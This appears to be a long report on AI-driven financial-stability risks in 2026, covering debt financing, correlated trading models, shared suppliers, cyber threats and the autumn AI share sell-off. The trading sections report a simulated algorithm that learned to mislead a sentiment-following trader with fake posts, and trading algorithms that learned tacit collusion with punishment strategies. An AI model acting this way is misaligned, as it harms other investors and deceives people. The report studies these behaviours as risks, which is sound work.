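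Real AI deals fall between these extremes. OpenAI and Anthropic earn billions of dollars from outside customers and have raised money from many investors, so their orders are not purely circular. But the companies involved can be very closely connected. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and owns a stake in OpenAI, which is also due to rent the Ohio campus for which Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the guarantee takes effect as the leases begin, shrinks over 20 years and pays out if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose a customer and the value of its stake, and also have to pay the campus's rent or debts.

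An analyst can subtract the purchases a supplier has funded from its sales, but only if the companies disclose enough. In November, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread.

### The comparison with 2008

*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), written by six ECB economists as part of the bank's November review, compares AI financing with the years before the 2008 crisis. Lichtenberg lists five similarities: debt-like commitments kept off balance sheets, circular revenue, credit ratings that investors may doubt, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and growing leverage outside banks.

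The first similarity, keeping debt off the balance sheet, is the closest. Before 2008, banks such as Citigroup set up separate companies to hold mortgage securities, whose debts did not appear on the banks' balance sheets. In December 2007, after its companies could no longer borrow, Citigroup took $49 billion of their assets onto its own balance sheet. The ECB expects a slower version of this if AI earnings disappoint. Cloud companies would gradually have to record their debt-like commitments as data centres open and leases start, and their credit ratings could fall.

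The companies that Citigroup set up relied on short-term loans, which lenders could refuse to renew within weeks. Hyperion's bondholders, by contrast, cannot demand early repayment just because they are nervous. They can sell their bonds at a lower price, but the venture keeps the money it borrowed. The BIS nevertheless warns that many vehicles also use bank credit lines and may have to refinance at a bad time. A developer whose construction loan falls due in a market panic could be unable to replace it, as happened to the vehicles of 2007.

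Loans are dangerous when they outlast the assets they paid for, as 24-year bonds would if they funded chips that are obsolete after five years. Hyperion's $27 billion is for long-lived buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Its bondholders face a different risk, which is that nobody else will pay a good price for such a large, specialised campus.

The borrowers are also in better condition than many of the households that took out mortgages before 2008. The largest cloud companies are profitable, and their strong cash flows had limited their need for debt until 2026, according to the Yicai news service's summary of the Fed's November report. Rising earnings forecasts had lowered the ratio of American share prices to expected earnings over the previous year. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate.

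This reply is less convincing about the future than about the past. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote before most of the 2026 borrowing, and they added that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. Those expectations have since become very demanding. ECB president Christine Lagarde wrote in a letter to members of the European Parliament that analysts expected technology companies in the S&P 500 to increase their earnings per share by about 45% a year over the next three to five years (Lagarde, 2026). At that rate, earnings per share would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five. Lagarde also noted that some large companies' recent results had disappointed investors.

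The companies with strong balance sheets are mainly cloud companies and chipmakers. Many developers and AI labs have weaker finances and depend on contracts with those companies. The comparison with 2008 is therefore more useful for these smaller borrowers and their lenders than for Microsoft or Alphabet.

### Who holds the debt

If a developer fails, investors in riskier debt lose money first, while investors in the safest bonds can rely on a large company's promise to pay. Lichtenberg reports that the riskier debt belongs to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt funds.

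Life insurers buy long-term debt because they owe pensions and other payments decades from now. Many have little money of their own relative to their assets. Leverage at life insurers remained high by historical standards, according to Yicai's summary. Suppose an insurer has assets of 100, including 5 in risky data-centre debt, and owes 92 to its policyholders, which leaves 8 of its own money. If the data-centre debt loses 40% of its value, the insurer loses 2, which is 2% of its assets but a quarter of its own money.

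Pension funds would probably lose more on shares than on AI debt. Suppose a fund with assets of 100 has 20 in AI shares, 3 in AI companies' bonds and 2 in private data-centre loans. If the shares fall by 40%, the bonds by 10% and the loans by 20%, the fund loses 8 on its shares and only 0.7 on the debt. An adviser still needs to add up all three holdings, because they depend on the same companies and the fund may have treated the bonds and loans as protection against a fall in shares.

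The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and the utilities that supply them. A 5% loss on that exposure would cost the banks about $50 billion. The exposure includes loans to some of the most creditworthy companies in the world, and the Fed still considers the banking system sound. But the claim that banks have little direct exposure is easier to defend for the euro area than for the United States.

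European investors also lend directly to American technology companies. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Le Big tech affollano i mercati Ue* (2026) puts these companies' euro bonds at €40 billion. 金融界's *欧洲央行警告！美巨头万亿AI融资，或加剧欧元区信贷风险* (2026), a summary of an ECB blog post, reports that this is a small part of the market, but that the companies accounted for nearly 10% of new issues and that Amazon and Alphabet had become the largest corporate issuers of 2026.

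The post's main concern was that technology companies' bonds could raise borrowing costs for everyone else. If investors have only so much money for bonds, they may buy fewer from European companies and governments, which would then have to offer higher yields. Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe* reported this as a warning to governments. Lagarde wrote in November that the technology companies' own borrowing costs had risen, but that the effects on similar corporate bonds had been small and temporary, and that government yields had not changed significantly as a result. She expected AI companies to issue many more bonds in the coming years.

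Lagarde said the euro area's exposure to AI debt was low for now, and that she expected losses to come mainly from falling share prices and contagion between markets. In an earlier simulation, in May, the ECB similarly found that a severe worldwide shock to private credit would cause limited direct losses for euro-area institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds lost more when the simulated shock spread to shares, high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies.

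Regulators often lack the information that such exercises need about who holds what. For example, a pension fund may own part of a private credit fund that has lent to a data-centre developer. The developer's tenant may be an AI lab that relies on money from a chipmaker. Fed governor Michael Barr, quoted by Lichtenberg, warned that this opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans may withdraw from all of them.

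## Banks and traders that depend on the same AI systems

Many financial firms now use AI to assess loan applicants, detect fraud, manage portfolios and trade. If they rely on the same models or suppliers, one error or outage can cause losses at many of them at once, even if AI companies are profitable and their shares are fairly priced.

### Why similar models place similar orders

When thousands of people trade a share, some overestimate its value and others underestimate it, so many of their errors cancel out. AI models that learned from much the same data may all err in the same direction. If N traders make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

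(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders reduces only the part of the average error that they don't share. Suppose 100 traders each typically misjudge a share's value by $10. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by $1. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about $7, and even a million traders would barely reduce that.

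In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each order that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared the rest. Averaging across even an unlimited number of such models would have removed only about half of the remaining variance. More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. A fund that divides its trading between models from two leading developers may therefore be less diversified than its managers think. But the link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs compared were all drawn from the same seven models.

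Similar orders can also make prices more accurate. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. They then showed every model the same false commentary in every round, claiming that the asset's displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. The test was severe, because each market contained only one type of model and no informed investors who could profit by betting against the models.

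A trader could profit by spreading false commentary. In an experiment described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a trading algorithm that controlled posts on a simulated social network learned to mislead a trader that followed public sentiment, which raised the algorithm's profit by about 50%.

The same survey reports Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is compatible with the correlation that Ross and colleagues found, since models that ignore one another can still misread the same news in the same way. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that some language models form speculative bubbles without an outside shock, although earlier studies had found that older models formed bubbles less than people did. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven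 finance* reports that language models in ECB simulations were less coordinated than algorithms that learn by trial and error, but less predictable. None of the studies in the survey measured herding by AI agents in live trading.

In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, notes that high-frequency traders, which used older algorithms, did not start the crash but made it worse as buyers and sellers withdrew. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes a similar risk from language models. If many of them set the same stop-loss, a price at which they sell automatically, they would all sell at once and could start a fire sale.

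### Algorithms that learned to hold back

AI traders might also learn to act like a cartel. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two algorithms are given an asset's value. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. If both algorithms buy heavily, they push the price towards the asset's value and lose much of their profit. They would earn more if both bought less, but each could then gain by buying more than the other.

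The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. They learned by trial and error which of 15 order sizes to choose. After each trade, an algorithm revised its estimate of what that order was worth in that situation:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. The algorithms often placed random orders at first, but later they almost always chose the order with the highest estimated value. When there was little random trading, final profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three quarters of the way to those of a perfect cartel.

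To find out how the algorithms sustained these profits, the researchers disturbed the price after training. The algorithms did not react to a tiny disturbance. After a larger one, both traded more aggressively for about two periods, which cost them money, and then returned to smaller orders. In effect, each had learned to punish the other for buying too much. When the researchers removed the previous period's price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profits disappeared.

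When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms also earned extra profits, but through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If a large order loses money by chance, the algorithm lowers its estimate of how profitable that order is and stops placing it, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If a large order does well by chance, the algorithm repeats it until the estimate becomes accurate. Over time, both algorithms discard large orders that would have been profitable.

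Such collusion mainly harms other investors, because prices contain less information and trading becomes more expensive. It might also worsen a crash, since prices move further in a less liquid market, but the experiment did not test this.

Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and the market it models is far simpler than a real one. The algorithms were identical, faced no new competitors and needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one trade a second, that would take between eight months and 1,600 years. A firm could train its algorithm faster in a simulator, but it would have to guess how its rivals' algorithms behave. The researchers' theory also predicts less collusion as the number of informed traders rises.

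Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, which the researchers rule out. This objection concerns the word "collusion" rather than the measured profits, but it matters for enforcement because a regulator would have no agreement to prosecute.

### How one supplier can stop many firms

Suppose each of ten banks has an AI system that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all ten will practically never fail together. If all ten use one supplier that fails just as often, they fail together three or four times a year. Each bank is as reliable as before, but when its system fails, its customers can no longer turn to another of the ten.

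A faulty model can be harder to notice than a failed cloud service because it can go on producing plausible answers for months. Suppose ten banks use a model that predicts losses of 2% on their loans, and the true figure is 5%. Each bank would lose $3 more than it expected on every $100 it has lent. If each had $6 of its own money for every $100 of loans, all ten would lose half of that money at the same time.

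Weistroffer's ECB study *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026) found that firms can share a risk even if they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The Bank of England warned in November that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between financial firms. It added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

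Sharing a supplier has advantages too. A large supplier can afford better backup systems than a small bank, and if it screens payments for many banks, it can use what it learns from a fraud at one bank to protect the others. A rule that forced banks to use different suppliers could therefore make simultaneous failures rarer but increase the total number of outages and frauds.

### The bank outages of November 2026

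On Monday 16 November 2026, customers of several large American banks, including Chase, Wells Fargo and Capital One, reported problems with their online accounts. *Widespread US bank system glitches plague customers* (Combs, 2026) also lists Bank of America. A Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights had happened shortly before, and many people suspected AI was to blame.

The companies described a technical problem and denied a cyberattack (Washenko, *Customers at major banks report difficulty accessing accounts online*, 2026). Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage (Tangermann, *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?*, 2026). Reports of problems with Google's and Amazon's services also rose on the day of the bank outages, which could point to a common supplier. But these reports came from users, who often cannot tell whether a bank, a cloud company or their own connection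 has failed.

*Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 24 November the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed the recent glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching. If he is right, the problems came from work to protect the systems, and AI was at most an indirect cause. His explanation could also account for why the outages coincided, because banks that use the same software have to repair the same flaws. But one executive's statement does not establish what happened at the other banks. The outages show that many banks can have trouble on the same day, but not that a shared AI model or supplier failed.

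### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Stronger AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws in software, but an attacker may need only one that the bank has not yet repaired. Suppose a bank has 100 serious flaws and a 99% chance of repairing each in time. The chance that at least one stays open is 63%. If AI doubles the number of flaws that people discover, that chance rises to 87%. If AI also raises the bank's chance of repairing each flaw in time to 99.9%, the chance that at least one stays open falls to 18%.

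Banks have some advantages over attackers because they can examine their own source code, which outsiders usually cannot see, and use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. But they must test each repair before installing it, since an untested patch could cause an outage, and attackers can exploit the flaw until the patch is installed.

European authorities think AI may be helping cyberattackers more than the banks they target. The ECB study *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026) argues that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster while protection becomes more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Even well-protected banks may lack access to the most advanced models or depend on suppliers with weaker security. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, warned in *Addressing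 frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that flaws could be found faster, leaving less time to respond. ECB president Christine Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, EconoTimes reported in *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

### From a payment failure to a run

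A cyberattack can threaten a bank even if the attacker steals nothing. Customers who cannot reach their accounts may not know whether the bank has a computer problem or is running out of money. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and has 15 in cash. If it reopens after two days offline and customers withdraw 25, it must borrow 10 or sell loans, perhaps for less than they are worth. Each customer then has a reason to withdraw before the others, even though the bank was sound when the attack began.

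Deposit insurance reduces this fear, but it pays out only when a bank fails, so it does not help someone who cannot pay the rent today. Many companies also keep more in their accounts than the insurance covers.

The failure can also spread through payments between banks. Suppose Bank B has 4 in cash, expects 10 from Bank A and owes 9 to Bank C. If an attack stops A from paying, B cannot pay C, even though B's own systems work. A central bank can lend B the missing money if B has acceptable collateral and the central bank's payment system is running. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the European Systemic Risk Board considers it essential to protect major payment and settlement systems.

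### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the hackers prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft therefore shows that a firm's own AI tools can give intruders another way in, which is a reason to limit what those tools can access, but it isn't evidence that AI made the hackers much more capable.

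It is also a poor guide to what would happen at a bank. Banks can often freeze or recall a suspicious transfer, while a completed crypto transfer is usually final. Bank customers may also have deposit insurance, which customers of a crypto exchange normally lack.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to check that payment orders are genuine. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* discussed weaknesses that the two AI developers had found and reported to the American government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They had also restricted access to the findings, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

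A serious weakness would affect banks and crypto-assets differently. A bank has its own records of who owns what, so it can correct a fraudulent transfer. It can also replace a weak method, although it would have to change many connected systems, including its suppliers'. With a crypto-asset such as bitcoin, anyone who can produce the right digital signature can move the coins, and no central authority can return them. To replace the signature method, the people who run the network would have to agree on a new one, and owners would then have to move their coins, which those who have lost their keys could not do.

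Crypto prices could fall before anybody forged a digital signature. If investors came to believe that a coin had a 5% chance of becoming worthless, its value would fall by about 5%. The price could drop much further if owners raced to sell or faced margin calls.

Banks may need to prepare for new cyberattacks before they know the details. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) warned in the spring that AI and quantum computing could speed up the development of tools for breaking into information systems, and concluded that at least some security strategies needed to be reassessed. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully but not slow their research, because discoveries may not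 stay within one country or a few laboratories.

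## The AI share sell-off of October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell about 18% between its October 2026 record and 20 November. By 4 December it had regained about a third of the loss. The sell-off put pressure on companies that had come to rely on borrowed money, and it is early evidence of how losses on AI shares spread.

### Falls and rebounds by date

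The first sharp fall came on Thursday 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections, when the Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, puts that close 11.9% below the October record, which implies a record near 27,600. The index was already about 7% below its record on 4 November, so more than half of the decline happened before that day's fall.

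The index recovered to about 25,100 by 13 November and then lost 10% in a week, its worst week since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday and rose 17%, but the whole market fell heavily the next day. The S&P 500 and the Dow Jones index ended the week in a correction, at least 10% below their recent highs.

On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier that month, and AI shares jumped. They fell again over the next two days. On Wednesday the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% during the day but closed 0.3% lower (ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026)). The Composite then climbed to 24,773 by 3 December. It lost 2.4% the next day, after disappointing news about OpenAI's revenue and a report that Nvidia would miss a filing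 deadline (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)).

| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Below October record |
|---|---|---|
| October record | About 27,600 | – |
| 4 November | About 25,700 | 7% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 12% |
| 13 November | About 25,100 | 9% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18% |
| 24 November | 23,734 | 14% |
| 25 November | 23,586 | 15% |
| 3 December | 24,773 | 10% |
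| 4 December | 24,187 | 12% |

The Composite was up 19% for the year at its October record, down almost 3% on 20 November and up 4% on 4 December.

### Why the two Nasdaq indexes give different figures

News reports often say "the Nasdaq" without specifying whether they mean the Nasdaq Composite or the Nasdaq 100. The Nasdaq 100 contains about 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, so big AI companies have more weight in it than in the Composite. It fell 6.4% on 5 November and, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026), about 2.8% on 4 December. On both days it fell about a sixth further than the Composite.

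If that ratio held throughout, on 20 November the Nasdaq 100 was about 21% below its record, and at the close on 25 November it was about 17% below. At its lowest that day, it was probably about 20% below. The largest technology companies may therefore have been in a bear market, whereas the Composite had fallen 18% by 20 November, just short of the 20% that defines one.

The two indexes also have different levels. On 4 December the Nasdaq 100 was near 26,850. Comparing that number with the Composite's record of 27,600 would suggest a fall of less than 3%, when the Composite had fallen 12%.

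### Interest rates, elections and financing

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in more than three years. Later that month, pressure from the bond market was already weighing on shares, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq still set a record in October. Rising yields also do not explain two of the worst days of the sell-off, when yields fell as investors bought safe bonds. The 10-year Treasury yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November and from 5.08% to 5.02% on 4 December. Between those two falls the yield rose by about a quarter of a percentage point, yet the Nasdaq Composite gained 2%.

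Higher rates may still have made AI shares more fragile. In October 2025, the median AI share's price implied a gap of about 3.2 percentage points between its required return and its expected growth rate. If the required return rose by a quarter point, as the yield did, the price would fall by about 7%. For the price to fall by 18%, the gap would have to widen by 0.7 points, so investors must also have lowered their growth forecasts or demanded more reward for risk.

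In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher regulation of AI and slower construction of data centres. They also won the governorship of Texas, one of the states where companies are building the most data centres. The Dow rose 3% on 4 November, its largest gain on the day after a midterm election since 1982, and the fall came on 5 November. Investors may have taken a day to consider what the results meant for data centres, or they may have been reacting to something else.

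The elections are a better explanation of which shares fell most on 5 November than of the timing. Limits on data-centre construction would reduce sales of chips and power equipment, while companies that already own data centres could charge more for scarce capacity. The chip makers AMD and Nvidia lost 17.3% and 9.3%, and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, lost 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2% and 4%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, fell 9.8%, perhaps because it needs to keep borrowing and building to grow. However, doubts about financing would have produced much the same pattern, because a builder that cannot borrow also orders fewer chips.

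Those doubts had been growing for months. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites the ECB's finding that free cash flow at most large American cloud companies turned negative in 2026. He forecasts that the biggest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030. If they borrowed half of that, each extra percentage point of interest would cost them $27.5 billion a year. They could afford this if AI earned the hundreds of billions a year needed to justify the spending. A greater danger is that lenders refuse to fund the weaker companies building AI infrastructure.

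Doubts about financing can explain why investors reacted so strongly to bad news, but not why they sold on a particular day. The ECB's report appeared on 18 November, in the middle of the worst week, but most of the borrowing it described was already public.

### Nvidia's chief executive and its results

Huang had resigned by 12 November, amid a personal scandal that also drew scrutiny from lawmakers. The market as a whole did not fall at once, and the Composite closed about 3% higher on 13 November than on 5 November.

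Nvidia's shares then fell 23% in the week to 20 November, while companies on the Nasdaq together lost more than $4 trillion in value. Even if Nvidia had started that week at its record value of $5.7 trillion, it would have lost $1.3 trillion, or about a third of the total. The rest of the loss was in other companies' shares, though Nvidia's troubles may have contributed to it.

Huang's return gives a better idea of how much his departure mattered, because it reversed one proposed cause and left the others in place. The Composite had regained about 44% of the previous week's loss by the close on 24 November. This figure is only a rough guide to the effect of his departure, since shares often rebound after a steep fall and the scrutiny of Nvidia continued after he came back.

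During the same period Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier and about 40% more than in the three months to April. The selling continued. One reason is that investors who have already paid for rapid growth do not pay more when it arrives, and may pay less if they start to doubt it will continue.

Nvidia's revenue depends on its customers' spending. Its sales of $115.8 billion last quarter were equivalent to $463 billion a year, about 60% of what the five largest data-centre builders planned to spend in 2026, although Nvidia has other customers too. If lenders become reluctant, those builders will order less, and last quarter's sales are a poor guide to whether that will happen. According to Croucher, Nvidia also plans to be "disciplined and selective" about funding its customers and backing their loans, which could make its reported sales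 more reliable but smaller.

On 3 December senators questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips. On 4 December the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia was expected to miss that day's deadline for its quarterly report to the American securities regulator, and the shares fell 7.8%. Investors have less reason to rely on the published revenue figure until the full report appears, although a late report does not mean that the figure is wrong.

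### Anthropic's flotation and index funds

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November, its first sale of shares to the public, was the largest ever. An IPO this large can push down other share prices because investors may sell existing holdings to pay for the new shares. If investors want to keep a total of $1,000 in shares and buy $10 of a new company's shares, the total value of their existing shares must fall by $10, unless people move money into shares from elsewhere.

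Companies had already sold a lot of new shares in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its flotation and Alphabet $85 billion in a sale of additional shares. It quotes Jonas Goltermann of the research firm Capital Economics, who noted that share sales also surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, each time before a bear market. These are only three cases, and companies prefer to sell shares when prices are high, so heavy sales may result from high prices rather than cause the later fall.

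Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* counters that after two thirds of the 25 largest flotations in history, the S&P 500 rose over the following year. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because American shares rise in about three years out of four. Purcell, of the private bank Coutts, has a stronger reply, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that American companies would sell $675 billion of shares in 2026. That would be only the 23rd largest amount in 30 years relative to the value of the market.

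The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the ECB warned that a wave of large IPOs could signal late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026), a special feature in the ECB's November review, considers such IPOs together with index funds.

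An index fund holds shares of every company in an index in proportion to the company's weight, so when a new company joins, the fund must buy its shares at whatever the market price is. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells 10% of its shares to the public, and index funds own a tenth of the tradable shares of every company in the index. When the new company joins, the funds must buy $10 billion of its shares, and they sell a little of everything else to pay for them. Other traders know the date in advance and can buy first, which pushes the price up before the funds buy.

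A larger adjustment comes when founders and early investors become free to sell. If the tradable part of the company rises from 10% to 50%, its weight in the index rises and the funds must buy another $40 billion. But the early owners can then sell up to $400 billion, so the funds would absorb only a small part of the kind of selling that hurt internet shares when similar restrictions expired in 2000.

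These purchases cannot explain the November fall. Under Nasdaq's new rules, a very large company can join the Nasdaq 100 after 15 trading days, with a weight that depends on how many of its shares are tradable (Mellon's *Market Observations*). New companies previously waited at least three months in most cases. Even under the new rules, Anthropic could not join before about 10 December. The asset manager Aristotle Capital estimated that index funds would have to buy between $15 billion and $30 billion of shares when three very large newly listed companies first entered the indexes. The upper figure is less than 1% of the value that Nasdaq companies lost in the week to 20 November. Even if every dollar of other shares that funds sold to pay for these purchases lowered other companies' value by five dollars, the selling would explain only about 4% of the loss.

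Anthropic's flotation may have mattered more for the information it produced, because investors could now compare a daily price for a leading AI developer with the valuations of private rounds. That price was not obviously bad news, since the shares rose 17% on the first day, fell more than 8% on the second, and were still about 7% above the offer price. The general fall on the Friday may have pulled Anthropic down, rather than the reverse.

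Index funds can also spread a fall in AI shares to unrelated companies. When investors withdraw money, the fund sells some of every share it holds. Siciliano (2024), writing for the ECB, reported evidence that index investing may make share prices move together more and markets more volatile. Selling by index funds may have contributed to the fall on 20 November, when the whole market fell. It was probably less important on 4 December, when technology shares in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8% but five of the index's eleven sectors did not fall.

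### How far the losses spread

Forced selling was probably small at first. Exchange-traded funds that promise a multiple of the market's daily return held about $200 billion in July. If all that money had been in funds that double the daily return of the Nasdaq 100, the funds would have had to sell about $26 billion of shares on 5 November, around 1% of the $2.3 trillion the index lost that day.

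Funds that aim for steady volatility may have sold more. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move, rose by more than 65% that day to 27.45, which corresponds to typical daily moves of about 1.7%, up from about 1% the day before. To keep its expected swings constant, a fund would have had to sell two fifths of its shares, though such funds often adjust over several days. The recovery during trading on 25 November suggests that forced sales had not overwhelmed buyers, as they would in a fire sale.

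Government bond yields fell on 5 November, 25 November and 4 December, so the bonds gained value while shares lost it. Bonds did not suffer the forced selling that occurs when funds urgently need cash. This fits the Bank of England's finding of limited spillovers between markets.

AI companies that depend on outside money fared worse. Oracle's shares reached their lowest level in more than three years on 4 December, and CoreWeave's fell sharply again. A low share price makes selling new shares an expensive substitute for borrowing, though it does not raise the interest on existing debt. A company raising $10 billion must sell a 10% stake if it is worth $100 billion afterwards and a 20% stake if it is worth $50 billion. Borrowing had also become more expensive for technology companies, though Lagarde saw little lasting effect on similar companies' bonds.

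Some losses take longer to appear. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owns a large stake in OpenAI, which has no daily share price. A fall in the stake's value may not show until OpenAI next raises money or SoftBank revalues the stake, and SoftBank's lenders could then ask for more collateral. Asian chip manufacturers' share prices can fall at once, but a cut in American construction would reduce their sales only after they had filled existing orders.

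Governments can lose income too. Ireland's central bank warned on 19 November that AI shares pose risks to the country, which relies heavily on large technology companies for tax revenue and jobs (The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026)). The ECB judged that optimism about AI had partly offset the damage from an energy shock. Losing that optimism could expose weaknesses unrelated to technology.

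It was too early to see any effect on household spending. The number of American jobs fell by 6,000 in November, although forecasters had expected a rise of 85,000. But the official survey counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so it mostly missed the worst week for shares. Unemployment fell to 4%, mainly because people left the workforce.

By 4 December, the fall in share prices had not become a banking or general credit crisis. The S&P 500 was still up about 7% since the start of the year. Futures prices implied a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates again on 9 December, which investors would have been unlikely to expect if they thought the financial system was in danger.

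### A higher cost of finance or a panic

Croucher thinks investors were reacting mainly to how companies pay for AI, and that AI could thrive even while many of its funders lose money. On this reading, investors and lenders now want a higher return, so fewer projects are worth building. This would lower share prices much as a rising discount rate does in Pástor and Veronesi's model of the internet boom, but the cause would be scarcer finance rather than wider adoption. Hank Smith of the investment firm Haverford Trust told NPR that AI shares had recovered quickly from earlier falls but that this one was different, and that AI could be out of favour through 2027.

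Dan Ives of Wedbush, who had also thought February's sell-off of software shares excessive, called the November fall "panic driven". He blamed the elections, Huang's departure and the Federal Reserve, and considered selling a mistake. The large cloud companies' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations, which supports his view, but an expensive share can fall while profits grow. If a company's expected earnings rise by 5% and its share price falls by 18%, investors are paying 22% less for each dollar of earnings. That could reflect panic or a lasting change in what they are willing to pay.

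The news of 4 December concerned demand, so it fits neither reading well. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. In the easiest of Peterson's cases, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 31% a year, or about 4.6% every two months. Two months without growth do not rule this out, especially since $50 billion is already about twice the yearly revenue he started from. But if sales stayed flat for a year, AI companies would be worth less even if finance became cheap again.

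The following data could help to separate the three explanations.

| What to check | Lasting rise in the cost of finance | Panic | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra yield on AI companies' new bonds, compared with Treasuries | Stays high after share prices settle | Falls back within months | Rises most for companies that depend on a few AI customers |
| Construction plans for 2027 | Companies cut projects even though customers are waiting | Little change | Companies cut projects because capacity is unused |
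| Sales of AI developers | Keep growing until computing capacity runs short | Keep growing | Stay flat or fall |
| Forecasts of chip makers' earnings | Fall after customers cut orders | Keep rising | Fall along with developers' sales |

Free cash flow is harder to interpret. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners, quoted by Croucher, expects slower spending to leave cloud companies with more cash and make the boom last longer. But their free cash flow would also improve if they stopped building for lack of demand. An analyst therefore needs to check whether the improvement comes from higher revenue or lower spending.

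The effect on construction also depends on which companies have to pay more to borrow. If borrowing costs rose only for Oracle, CoreWeave and other companies that rely heavily on outside finance, stronger companies could take over some of their projects. If Microsoft and Alphabet also had to pay much more, construction would probably slow across the industry.

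## Official estimates of what an AI crash would do

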